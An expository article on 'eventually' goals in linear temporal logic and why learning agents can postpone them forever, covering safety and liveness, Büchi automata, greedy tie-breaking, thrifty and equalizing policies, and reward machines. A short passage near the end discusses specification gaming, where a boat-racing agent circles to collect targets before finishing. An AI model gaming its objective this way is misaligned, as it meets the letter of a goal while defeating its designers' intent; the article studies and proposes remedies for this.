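# "Eventually" goals in temporal logic and agents that postpone them forever

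## What "eventually" requires, and how such goals are given to an agent

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system should behave over time. Computer scientists have used it since the 1970s to specify programs and protocols, and more recently to set goals for robots and other learning agents. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the best-known of these languages, describes one infinite history, step by step. Its basic operators include "eventually", written F. The formula F X means that X holds now or at some later step.

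Suppose a system has two states, 0 and 1. An agent starts in 0, chooses the next state at each step, and has the goal of eventually reaching 1. The plan "go to 1 at step n" meets this goal for every n. As n grows, the plan matches "stay in 0 forever" for more steps, and in the limit it becomes that plan, which fails. Because the goal permits every finite delay and forbids only an infinite one, there is no particular step at which the agent has to move. It can therefore stay in 0 at each step, which is always a permissible choice, and never reach 1.

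### Safety and liveness

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew the underlying distinction in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, a liveness property that something good happens at some time. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the second half of this precise and gave the pair of definitions that later work builds on. They model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops just repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. Then:

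- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states, whatever is in it, has some continuation that lands in P.

Freedom from deadlock is a safety property because a deadlock occurs at an identifiable step and nothing afterwards undoes it. Termination is a liveness property, since a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider argued that no sensible definition of liveness could be more permissive than theirs. If no continuation of some beginning could satisfy the property, that beginning would be a bad thing that the property rules out, and the property would be partly a safety property.

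No finite observation can therefore refute a liveness property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a version of LTL in which a monitor watching a system returns "true" or "false" only when no continuation could change the answer, and otherwise returns "unknown". For F X, the verdict is "unknown" until X occurs and "true" from then on, but never "false". For "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", a monitor is useless because the verdict stays "unknown" forever. Any observed beginning could continue with nothing but unanswered requests, or with nothing but acknowledgements.

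The definitions also show how an agent can fail without ever making an identifiable mistake. Suppose its only rule is never to make the goal impossible. This rule is enough for a safety property, because any history that violates the property has a finite beginning after which the property can no longer be satisfied, and the agent never lets that happen. But for "reach state 1 eventually" in the two-state system, the rule excludes nothing, because state 1 is always one step away. The agent can stay in state 0 forever without breaking the rule.

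Alpern and Schneider credit Gordon Plotkin with a geometric way to put this. Two histories are close if they agree for a long time. Amjad and colleagues use a standard distance, in which two histories that share their first k states and differ at the next one are 2^−k apart. "Go to 1 at step 10" is then 2^−10, or about a thousandth, away from "never go", and "go to 1 at step 20" is about a millionth away. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, and safety properties are exactly the closed sets. A set is dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every point of the space, and liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. F X is dense but not closed, because histories that satisfy it come arbitrarily close to "never go", which does not satisfy it.

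Many goals combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any specification can be split into a safety part, which a finite observation can refute, and a liveness part, which it cannot refute and where the problem of postponement arises.

### The operators, and what they leave open

LTL builds formulas from basic statements about the current state, the usual "and", "or" and "not", and a few temporal operators. A delivery robot gives an example of each:

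- F dock: the robot is at its dock now or at some later step.
- G ¬stairs ("always"): the robot is off the stairs now and at every later step.
- ¬door U key ("until"): the robot gets the key at some step, and at every step before that it stays away from the door.

"Until" is the standard example of a mixed property. The safety part is that the agent must not touch the door before it finds the key, and the liveness part is that it must eventually find the key. F is a special case of "until", since F X is equivalent to "true U X". G X is equivalent to "not F not X". There is also a "next" operator, for what holds one step later.

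After each step of a history, we can rewrite a formula to state what the rest of the history must still satisfy. In 2016 Sickert, Esparza and colleagues based a translation of LTL on this operation in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*. For G X, a step with X leaves G X, and a step without X leaves "false", which nothing can satisfy. For F X, a step with X leaves "true", and a step without X leaves F X unchanged. An agent that has gone a million steps without X therefore still has F X to satisfy, and the formula doesn't record the delay.

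F X belongs to a narrower class of liveness properties that Alpern and Schneider called absolute liveness. If a history satisfies such a property, it still does after any finite stretch of other behaviour is added at the front. An agent can therefore idle for any finite time first and still satisfy the goal. The request-and-acknowledgement goal is a liveness property but not an absolute one. A history with no requests or acknowledgements satisfies it, but the same history violates it once a request is added at the front. Idling first can violate this goal if a request arrives in the meantime and is never acknowledged, although any finite wait before the acknowledgement is still allowed.

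FG X, one of two common combinations of F and G, means that from some step on, X always holds. A robot that must reach a yellow zone and then stay there has a goal of this form, and it may spend any finite time outside the zone first. Alpern and Schneider report that Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness, and goals of this form show why. "Eventually stay in 0 for good" and "eventually stay in 1 for good" are both liveness properties, and no observation can refute either one, but they cannot both hold.

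GF X means that at every step, X occurs then or later. In other words, X happens infinitely often. Requirements of this form are called Büchi objectives, after the logician Julius Richard Büchi, and the usual example is patrolling. "Infinitely often" is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't limit the gaps between occurrences. Suppose X occurs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. GF X holds, but each gap is twice as long as the one before, and the first 1,048,576 steps contain only 21 occurrences. An agent following this schedule satisfies GF X even though the share of its time that it spends on X falls towards zero. As Amjad and colleagues point out, no finite record can show whether GF X holds. An observer can confirm that X has happened at least i times for any particular i, but GF X requires this for every i.

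Current work on learning agents uses formulas like these directly. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of navigation and robot-arm tasks. One of its goals is to visit both the blue and green regions infinitely often while never entering yellow or magenta. At each step the benchmark reports which regions the robot is in, but the default reward is zero, so each researcher has to supply a way of turning the formula into something an agent can learn from.

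### Agents, chances and discounting

An agent seldom fully controls its history. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and available action. Each state has a label listing the basic statements that are true there, so every run of the MDP yields a history that either satisfies a given formula or does not.

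A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the entire history so far, and it may randomise. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. An MDP and a policy together determine how likely each set of histories is. The policy's satisfaction probability is the chance that the resulting history satisfies the formula. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) follows the standard convention of calling a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher satisfaction probability.

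This criterion depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal, not on how soon. For example, suppose a robot must eventually get through one of two doors. The first opens on 90% of attempts and the second on 0.1%. A robot that keeps trying the first door needs about 1.1 attempts on average, and one that keeps trying the second needs 1,000. Both get through with probability 1, so both policies are optimal.

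Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, normally maximises a different quantity. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and the value of a policy is the expected discounted sum

r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + …

where λ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Give the agent in the two-state system a single reward of 1 when it first reaches state 1. With λ = 0.9, arriving at step 1 is worth 1, arriving at step 11 is worth about 0.35, and never arriving is worth 0. Now there is a reason to hurry, and waiting forever is the worst plan available.

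However, discounted reward and satisfaction probability can rank policies in opposite orders. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) compares two policies. The first is certain to produce the required event every ten steps. The second has a 0.5 probability of producing it at every step and a 0.5 probability of never producing it. The first is better for GF X, with a satisfaction probability of 1 against 0.5. But with a reward of 1 per event and λ = 0.9, the first has an expected discounted reward of about 0.6 and the second has 5. Moving λ closer to 1 does not reverse this ranking, because in the long run the first policy collects an average of 0.1 per step and the second collects 0.5. The two measures disagree because GF X requires only that the event keep recurring, while the sum of rewards depends mainly on how often it happens.

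### From a formula to an automaton

Whether a robot should now head for the green region may depend on whether it has already been to the blue one, and its current position does not contain that information. A small machine that runs alongside the MDP therefore keeps track of progress on the formula.

A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states, some of them marked as accepting, that reads a history one step at a time. (Many authors mark transitions instead, which doesn't change what the automata can express.) It accepts a history if some run on that history visits accepting states infinitely often. Requirements that a Büchi automaton can check are called omega-regular, and they include everything expressible in LTL and more.

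An automaton for F X needs only two states, "waiting" and "done". It stays in "waiting" as long as X is false, moves to "done", the accepting state, the first time X is true, and remains there. Postponement is difficult to handle because one more pass through the "waiting" loop never violates the goal, but staying in the loop forever does.

FG b means "from some step on, always b". For a goal of this form, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, use a three-state automaton. It starts in state 0 and can stay there whatever it reads. At any moment it can jump to state 1, which is accepting, without reading anything. It stays in state 1 as long as b holds. At the first step without b, it moves to state 2 and can never leave. The jump in effect declares that b will hold from then on, and the agent chooses when to make it.

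That free choice is a form of nondeterminism, which is risky when an agent has to resolve it as it acts. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but whose run has to commit at each step to which letter comes next. If fair coin tosses determine the letters, the probability of predicting correctly forever is 0, so a calculation with this automaton returns 0 even though the true satisfaction probability is 1.

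Removing all nondeterminism does not work either, because deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some omega-regular requirements, such as FG b. Deterministic automata with more elaborate acceptance conditions can express them all, but those conditions have no natural translation into rewards. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are a compromise that confines nondeterminism to an initial part without accepting states. In the final part every move is determined, and a run that enters it cannot go back. The automaton for FG b has this form. Moshe Vardi observed in 1985 that a limited form of nondeterminism does no harm in probabilistic verification. Sickert and colleagues showed how to convert any LTL formula into a limit-deterministic automaton that gives correct maximum probabilities in MDPs. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

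### The product of two rooms and an automaton

A robot starts in room A of a two-room flat with the goal FG b, where b means "in room B". The action "stay" always keeps the robot in its current room. The action "move" takes it to the other room with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The product MDP pairs each room with each automaton state and adds the jump as an action. Its transitions are listed below, omitting pairs with automaton state 2, from which success is impossible.

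| State | stay | move | jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, 0) | (A, 0) | (B, 0) with chance 0.9, else (A, 0) | (A, 1) |
| (B, 0) | (B, 0) | (A, 0) with chance 0.9, else (B, 0) | (B, 1) |
| (A, 1) | (A, 2) | (B, 1) with chance 0.9, else (A, 2) | none |
| (B, 1) | (B, 1) | (A, 2) with chance 0.9, else (B, 1) | none |

The state space now encodes the formula, so the robot only has to meet a Büchi objective, which is to visit an accepting state, (A, 1) or (B, 1), infinitely often. Under the best policy, the robot moves until it is in room B, jumps there, and then stays. This policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, since the chance of still being in A after k attempts to move is 0.1^k. A robot that jumps while it is still in A and then moves has only one attempt and succeeds with probability 0.9.

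The product also lets the robot procrastinate in a way that was not possible in the flat alone. If the robot goes to room B and stays there without ever jumping, its history satisfies FG b. But in the product it remains in (B, 0) forever and never visits an accepting state, so its probability of success there is 0. For any given policy, the product can underestimate the probability of satisfying the goal, as Hahn and colleagues note in the 2019 paper, but it never overestimates it. With a suitable automaton, the highest achievable probability is the same in the product as in the flat.

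To find that best probability, one looks for end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and get from any state to any other. Under any policy, the run eventually stays in some end component with probability 1. If that component contains an accepting state, the agent can keep returning to it. The highest satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. In the flat, (B, 1) with "stay" is an accepting end component. (B, 0) with "stay" and (A, 0) with "stay" are also end components, but they are not accepting. An agent can remain in either of them forever, even though the accepting component is only a step or two away.

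### Why a good policy always exists in a finite model

The goal does not require the agent to linger there. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2019), in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs*, recall from earlier work that every finite MDP has a memoryless and deterministic optimal policy for a Büchi objective. The same holds for the objective of reaching a set of states once. In the product, one fixed action per state is therefore enough to attain the maximum satisfaction probability. In the original MDP, the agent needs only enough memory to track the automaton's current state, which is finite. In the flat, this means remembering whether it has jumped.

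Such a policy cannot follow the schedule 1, 2, 4, 8 either, because lengthening the gap each time requires an ever-growing count, which a memoryless policy cannot store. In a deterministic product, the gap between visits to an accepting state can never exceed the number of product states. If the product involves chance, the gaps vary, but their average length is finite once the run has settled into a set of states that it keeps revisiting.

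An MDP with infinitely many states may have no best policy. Kiefer and colleagues describe such MDPs in which the agent must return to a starting point infinitely often, and every trip carries some risk of permanent failure. The farther out the agent turns round, the smaller the risk. Any policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0, because the risks it takes do not keep shrinking. A policy that goes farther on each trip can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy reaches 1, because turning round a little farther out on the first trip would always be safer. The agent therefore has a reason to put off turning round.

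In a finite model, the satisfying policy exists and is simple, so if an agent with a pure Büchi objective postpones forever when it could have succeeded, the fault lies in how it arrived at its policy. This happens easily because methods that are safe with discounted rewards lose their guarantees without them. *Policy iteration*, for example, evaluates a policy, switches to actions that look better and repeats. Its classical improvement theorem does not cover undiscounted reachability, as *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) notes before proving a replacement. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows that even an agent with correct values can wait forever in the two-state system if it merely picks an action of highest value at each step. The other possible cause is something a designer adds to the goal, such as a second reward that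 the agent can keep collecting for as long as it postpones the goal.

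## A two-state system where the greedy policy waits forever

The usual way to turn a value function into a policy is the greedy rule, which selects a highest-value action at each step. In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, So and colleagues give a two-state system as a counterexample to this rule.

### Right values, wrong policy

A history of the system scores 1 if it ever contains state 1, and 0 if it doesn't. The value of an action, written Q, is the best score the agent can still get after taking it. Choosing 1 reaches the goal at once, so its Q is 1. Choosing 0 leaves the agent in state 0, from which it can go to 1 at the next step, so its Q is also 1. Since the two values are equal, the greedy rule allows either action. An agent that always picks 0 therefore follows the rule at every step but scores 0.

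At step 1, "choose 0" has value 1 because the plan "stay now, go at step 2" achieves the goal. At step 2, "choose 0" has value 1 because the plan "stay now, go at step 3" achieves it too. Each value is correct, but each depends on a different plan, and the agent only ever carries out the first action of each plan. It therefore chooses 0 at every step, a history that none of those plans would produce.

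Memory doesn't help here. Although So and colleagues define Q on whole histories, both actions still have value 1 after a million zeros. Evaluating the policy exposes the problem. If the agent will choose 0 at every later step, staying now has a success probability of 0 and going now has a success probability of 1. The optimal values don't reflect this because they assume that the agent will act optimally later.

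A discount factor removes the tie. With a single reward of 1 for first reaching state 1, as before, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Value without discount | Value with discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Go at step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go at step 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Go at step 11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Go at step 51 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Go at step n | 1 | 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Never go | 0 | 0 |

Without the discount, the value is 1 for every finite n and 0 for "never". With it, the values approach 0 as n grows, so there is no jump at "never". The action "go" has value 1, and "stay" has value 0.9, since the agent's best option after staying is to go at the next step. The comparison is the same every time the agent is in state 0, so a greedy agent goes immediately. Any discount factor below 1 has this effect if the values are exact. However, the gap between the two actions is only 1 − λ, so with λ = 0.999, a learner whose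 estimates are off by more than 0.001 may still wait.

Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, study an agent that has to reach a target before it leaves a safe region. They show that maximising the discounted reward is the same as maximising the chance of reaching the target before a random clock stops, which happens with probability 1 − λ at each step. With λ = 0.9, each step of waiting carries a 10% risk of losing the goal for good. This can make the agent reckless. It prefers a 50% chance of success at step 1, worth 0.5, to certain success at step 11, worth only 0.35.

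For goals of the form GF X, the same tie comes back after every visit. Suppose the agent in the two-state system has to be in state 1 infinitely often. Both actions then have value 1 in both states. The agent could visit state 1 a thousand times, then choose 0 forever, and still pick a highest-value action at every step. The tie recurs, according to So and colleagues, because "always (q until r)" is equivalent to "q until r, and from the next step on, always (q until r)". Each visit completes one "until" and leaves an identical one to be completed.

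As So and colleagues prove, the greedy rule does work for "always q" when q concerns only the current state. Such a goal is a safety property, so an agent achieves it by never making it impossible.

### Preserving value and collecting it

A policy is optimal if and only if it is *thrifty*, meaning that it preserves value at each step, and *equalizing*, meaning that it collects that value in the limit. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage gave this general condition in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) restated it in standard probability theory and extended it to more kinds of payoff.

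For the goal of reaching a target, the two conditions come from a simple piece of bookkeeping. Let V\* be the best possible chance of success from the starting state, and let V^π be the chance that policy π actually achieves. After t steps, define two quantities:

- Pₜ is the probability that the agent has already reached the target.
- Rₜ is the chance of success that is still available: the expected best chance from the current state, counting only histories that have not reached the target.

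At the start, the sum Pₜ + Rₜ equals V\*. It can never rise on average, and it falls whenever the agent takes an action that does not have the highest value. As t grows, Pₜ tends to V^π. Therefore

V\* − V^π = (V\* − lim (Pₜ + Rₜ)) + lim Rₜ.

The term in brackets is the value that the agent lost through bad actions. The last term is the value that was still available but that the agent never collected. A thrifty policy makes the bracketed term zero, and an equalizing policy makes the last term zero. In the two-state system, an agent that always chooses 0 has Pₜ = 0 and Rₜ = 1 at every step. It is thrifty, and its entire shortfall is in the last term. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) describe thrifty policies as those that make no "immediate, irremediable mistakes", and waiting one more step is never such a mistake.

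A gambling example separates the two kinds of loss. *Goal Problems in Gambling Theory* (Hill, 1999) describes a game called red-and-black, in which a gambler can bet any whole number of dollars from zero up to his current fortune. Suppose he has $2, wants $3, and wins each bet with probability 1/2. By Hill's formulas, his best chance of reaching $3 is 2/3 from $2 and 1/3 from $1.

| Policy, starting with $2 | Chance of reaching $3 | Lost through bad bets | Never collected |
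|---|---|---|---|
| Bet $1 each time until he has $3 or nothing | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet all $2 at once | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Bet $1 once, and stop betting if he loses | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The two middle policies do equally badly, but only one of them contains a bad bet. In the other, the gambler who has lost once still has a 1/3 chance, but he waits forever instead of taking it.

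Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, write that the two conditions characterise optimal plans "in great generality". They also connect these conditions to an Euler equation, which links decisions at neighbouring times, and a transversality condition, which concerns the limit. Economists use this pair in many models.

The second condition is easy to forget because it holds automatically in many problems. With a discount factor λ below 1 and bounded rewards, the remaining value at step t is multiplied by λᵗ, so it tends to 0 whatever the agent does. Every policy is then equalizing and any thrifty policy is optimal, which is why the greedy rule works. The second condition is also "moot" in the games of control and stopping studied in *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008), where every strategy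 is equalizing.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, get the same benefit without a discount. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, without building a model of the environment. They restrict it to finite MDPs in which no end component contains an unfinished state, so the agent cannot put off finishing forever. If there are n unfinished states, and the chance of finishing within n steps is always at least p > 0, the expected time to finish is at most n/p under any policy. The remaining value Rₜ then tends to 0, and they prove that every policy greedy with respect to the correct values is optimal. They add that the restriction is necessary, because with such an end component a greedy policy may cycle forever and score 0.

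Chang and Bansal's convergence proof also uses the expected time to finish in place of the discount. The proof for ordinary Q-learning relies on the discount to shrink the error in the values at each exact update. Chang and Bansal instead weight the error at each state by the longest expected time to finish from there, and show that each exact update multiplies the weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T, where T is the largest of these times. If T is 20 steps, each update removes at least 5% of the weighted error. In the two-state system T is infinite, so the proof doesn't show that the error shrinks.

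Three of the nine benchmark models that Chang and Bansal tested had waiting loops. For these, they first applied a standard procedure that collapses each maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) into a single state. If the episode ends at state 1 in the two-state system, this procedure removes "stay" and leaves "go" as the only action. The drawback is that someone has to know where the loops are before learning starts.

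### Breaking ties at random

Hahn and colleagues noticed the same kind of tie in 2018, in a product MDP with one state and two actions. Action *a* follows an accepting loop and action *b* a non-accepting one, and the goal is to take accepting transitions infinitely often. Both actions have value 1, because the agent can still switch permanently to *a* after any number of *b*'s. But an agent that always chooses *b* never achieves the goal. Hahn and colleagues therefore choose uniformly at random among all the actions of highest value, a rule they built into a tool called Mungojerrie. In the one-state model, the chance of *k* *b*'s in a row is 2⁻ᵏ, so *a* occurs infinitely often with probability 1.

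The two conditions explain why this works in any finite model with correct values. The random policy is thrifty because it only ever uses actions of highest value. To see that it is also equalizing, take any state from which success is still possible:

1. Some memoryless optimal policy exists, and it also uses only actions of highest value. If there are n states, it has a positive chance of taking an accepting transition within n steps.
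2. The random agent has a positive chance of happening to make the same choices for those n steps.
3. There are finitely many states, so we can take the smallest of these chances, q, which is still positive.
4. The chance that the agent goes kn steps without an accepting transition, while success remains possible, is at most (1 − q)ᵏ. This tends to 0 as k grows.

So with probability 1, the agent either takes accepting transitions infinitely often or reaches a state from which it cannot succeed. Since it never chose an action that lost value, it succeeds with the highest achievable probability. The same argument works when the goal is to reach a target once.

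Choosing at random slows the agent down. In the two-state system, it takes 2 steps on average instead of 1, which hardly matters. But suppose the agent has to walk 10 rooms down a corridor and can step forwards or backwards, except that a step backwards at the starting end leaves it where it is. Both directions have value 1 because it can always turn round later, so it chooses between them at random and needs 110 steps on average instead of 10. If each room instead has two actions and the wrong one sends the agent back to the start, 10 rooms take 2,046 steps on average and 20 rooms take about 2.1 million. These slow policies still count as optimal, as with the robot's two doors.

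Random exploration during training can hide the problem. Many learners take a random action with some small probability ε and follow the greedy policy otherwise. In the two-state system with ε = 0.1, an agent whose greedy policy is always to stay goes to state 1 with probability 0.05 per step, so it gets there after 20 steps on average. If its designer switches exploration off after training, the agent never gets there.

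Planning researchers also use randomness to escape loops. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) describes this as a common practice that helps avoid cycles but "blurs the results". Its experiments instead use deterministic policies, including one that tracks visited states and moves to the best unvisited state. In the two-state system, that policy would send the agent to state 1 immediately, but it would not work for patrolling, where the agent has to revisit places.

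A more direct remedy is to prefer the fastest of the tied actions, which is roughly what So and colleagues do with a timer. This need not make the agent much less likely to reach the goal. Hill reports a theorem that, even with countably many states, some memoryless strategy comes close to both the highest chance of reaching the goal and the shortest expected time to it.

Random tie-breaking can fail in an infinite model because there may be no tie to break. One of Hill's examples has three states, which we can call base, goal and ruin. A gambler wants to visit the goal infinitely often. Each visit sends him back to base, and ruin is permanent. At base he can stay put, or he can pick any whole number n and gamble, reaching the goal with probability 2⁻ⁿ, ruin with probability 3⁻ⁿ, and otherwise returning to base. If he repeats the same gamble forever, he is ruined with probability 1. But he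 can use n = 20 about a million times, then n = 21 about two million times, and so on, doubling the number of attempts each time. His total risk of ruin is then below 0.1%, and if he avoids ruin he keeps returning to the goal. He can make the risk as small as he likes by starting at a larger n, so the optimal value at base is 1.

Gamble n has value 1 − 3⁻ⁿ, which is always less than 1, and staying put has value exactly 1. Staying put is therefore the only action with the highest value, so a gambler who follows the greedy rule stays at base forever.

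## A recurring duty combined with rewards: no best policy exists

Hill's gambler had infinitely many gambles to choose from, but an agent with only one state and two actions can also lack a best policy if it has a recurring goal and collects separate rewards.

Designers have good reasons to give an agent both a recurring duty and rewards. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, where a dangling electrical wire blocks the shortest route. The robot can take a longer route or try to fix the wire, but trying to fix it permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5. If the robot earns a reward for each completed round and discounts later rewards, fixing the wire has the higher expected value, because the benefit of shorter rounds outweighs the risk.

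The proposed remedy is the omega-regular reward machine, a Büchi automaton whose transitions also carry rewards. The agent must first maximise its probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, which here means patrolling forever. The discounted reward decides only between policies that are equally likely to fulfil this duty.

### No policy earns the maximum

Suppose an agent writes one letter at each step, either a or b. Each a earns a reward of 1 and each b earns 0. The agent's duty is to write b infinitely often. This problem has no optimal policy (Lemma 1 of the paper).

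Consider the policy that writes n a's and then b's forever. Its discounted reward is

1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.9, this is about 6.5 for n = 10, 9.95 for n = 50 and 9.9997 for n = 100. The supremum is 10, but an agent earns 10 only if it never writes b, since a b at step k reduces the total by 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. Memory and randomness don't help, because the agent can take any policy that performs the duty and replace its first b with an a. The new policy still writes infinitely many b's, so it also performs the duty, and it earns more.

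We can also see this using the distance between histories from the first section. Two histories that share their first k letters differ in discounted reward by at most 10 × 0.9ᵏ, so histories that are close together earn nearly the same. The histories with infinitely many b's are dense, so their rewards come arbitrarily close to the 10 that "a forever" earns. In this example, the duty therefore leaves the supremum unchanged but rules out "a forever", the only history that attains it.

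In the two-state system, discounting gave the agent a reason to hurry because the reward was for reaching the goal. Here the reward is for everything except the duty, so discounting favours doing the duty late. A more patient agent waits longer. If it writes a's first and only b's afterwards, it needs 44 a's to get within 1% of the supremum with λ = 0.9, 459 with λ = 0.99 and 4,603 with λ = 0.999.

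### The linear program and two repairs

If the designer knows the model, Hahn and colleagues' calculation has two stages. They first work out the highest probability of performing the duty from each state and discard every action that lowers it. In the letter-writing example they discard nothing, because after an a the agent can still write infinitely many b's. They then use a linear program to find the highest discounted reward that the remaining actions allow. With only one state, the program looks for the smallest number v such that

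v ≥ 1 + 0.9v (for writing a) and v ≥ 0.9v (for writing b).

The answer is *v* = 10. The condition for *a* holds with equality, so an agent that follows the resulting policy writes *a* forever and violates the duty with probability 1. In Dubins and Savage's terms, the policy is thrifty with respect to the duty but not equalizing.

Hahn and colleagues offer two repairs:

- **A fixed switch.** The agent follows the reward-maximising policy until the rewards still to come are negligible, then changes permanently to a policy that performs the duty.
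- **A random switch.** The agent makes the same change with a small probability p at each step.

Both perform the duty with the highest achievable probability and come as close to the supremum as the designer likes, but the random switch has to be very unlikely at each step. In the example, an agent that switches with probability p at each step earns 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)), which is 9.17 for p = 1% and 9.91 for p = 0.1%. To match the 9.95 that the agent gets by switching after 50 steps, p has to be about 0.06%, which makes the average wait about 1,700 steps. The agent does better to go back to writing a's after each b. If it writes b with probability 0.5% at every step, it also earns 9.95, writes b about once every 200 steps and needs no memory.

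A best policy does exist when some reward-maximising policy also performs the duty. If a and b both earned 1, for instance, alternating between them would be optimal. *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward* (2015) gives an algorithm that finds a memoryless policy of this kind, if there is one, for goals that the agent must meet with probability 1. The designer can also settle for less than the maximum reward. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (2022) is about finding a policy that meets a temporal goal and earns more than a stated threshold. With a threshold of 9.9, "44 a's, then b's" is good enough. The designer has to choose the threshold, and a higher one permits a longer wait.

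### Learning in two phases

A learner that doesn't know the model cannot set up the linear program, so Hahn and colleagues build a new MDP from two copies of the product MDP. The agent starts in the reward copy, where it collects the usual rewards without a discount. At each step, it moves to the duty copy with probability 1 − λ. There the usual rewards stop, and each accepting transition has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of taking the agent to a final state, which gives a single reward f.

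This random stop replaces the discount, like the random clock in the previous section, so the agent's expected undiscounted total from the earning phase equals the original discounted reward. In the letter-writing example, an agent that writes the letter a during the earning phase and b afterwards gets 10 + f, and no policy gets more. The new problem has a best policy, although the original has none, because the earning phase now ends at random, after 10 steps on average, instead of when the agent chooses.

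The real environment contains no such event. If the agent imitated it by tossing a coin with the same odds, it would in effect discount its rewards twice and earn only 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Hahn and colleagues therefore transfer the learned policy with a switch after a fixed number of steps. The agent follows the earning policy for k steps and then the duty policy, where k is large enough that all later rewards are worth less than a chosen ε.

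Their main theorem concerns the value of the new MDP. For any ε, if f is large enough and ζ is then close enough to 1, this value exceeds

(best discounted reward among policies that are optimal for the duty) + f × (highest probability of performing the duty)

by at most ε. With a large f, even a small loss of probability outweighs any gain in reward. How large f must be depends on how close a policy can come to the highest probability without reaching it. If rewards differ by at most 10 between policies and a tempting risk lowers the chance of success by 0.2, f has to be about 50. If the risk is only 0.001, f has to be about 10,000. A learner does not know this gap in advance, so the theorem guarantees that a suitable f exists but does not supply it. In the experiments f was usually 10, though one benchmark used 500, and the researchers checked the learned values afterwards with linear programs,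 which require the model.

One of the nine benchmarks, called "promises", gives the agent an advance in return for a promise to fulfil an obligation, which the Büchi objective encodes. The product has 16 states, and Q-learning took 3,000 episodes and 0.71 seconds. The resulting values matched those from the linear programs, so the agent can come arbitrarily close to the best reward and still keep its promise. But the objective gives it no reason to keep the promise soon. A second paper by the same researchers, *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), lets rewards and transitions depend on what the agent promises about its future behaviour. Breaking a promise brings the worst possible payoff, however much reward the agent has collected. A promise to do something eventually is broken only if the agent never does it, so the penalty doesn't apply to an agent that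 does it late.

In their paper on reward machines, Hahn and colleagues also suggest using them against specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of its objective but not the intention. Their example is a boat-racing game that rewards hitting targets on the assumption that the player also wants to finish. They propose adding the requirement that the boat eventually finishes the race. If the boat can keep hitting targets by going round in circles, Lemma 1's argument applies too. A near-optimal boat circles until further targets are worth almost nothing and only then heads for the finish, so the requirement ensures that it finishes but doesn't stop it from circling for rewards first.

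### Long-run average reward

Discounting gives the most weight to early steps. The long-run average reward per step, also called the mean payoff, is an alternative that no finite stretch of behaviour can change. With this measure, a best policy does exist. *Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, 2005) proved this for two-player games on finite graphs, where a player gets the average reward for meeting the recurring goal and minus infinity for failing it. The result covers Büchi objectives because they are a special case of parity objectives.

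One optimal policy for the letter-writing agent is to write one a and then a b, two a's and then a b, three a's and then a b, and so on. As with the schedule 1, 2, 4, 8 in the first section, the b's never stop but their share tends to zero, so the average reward is exactly 1.

Like that schedule, this policy needs infinite memory. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) make the argument for an almost identical example in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*. If a deterministic policy with finite memory keeps writing b's, its runs of a's have some maximum length m, so its average is at most m/(m + 1). They also show how to build an optimal policy for any one-player game of this kind. In round i, the player makes the required visit, then follows the best reward policy for i steps.

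The two measures can rank the same policies very differently:

| Policy | Discounted reward (λ = 0.9) | Average reward | Infinitely many b's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a's, then b forever | 9.95 | 0 | yes |
| 50 a's and one b, repeated | 9.995 | 0.98 | yes |
| b with probability 0.5% at each step | 9.95 | 0.995 | with probability 1 |
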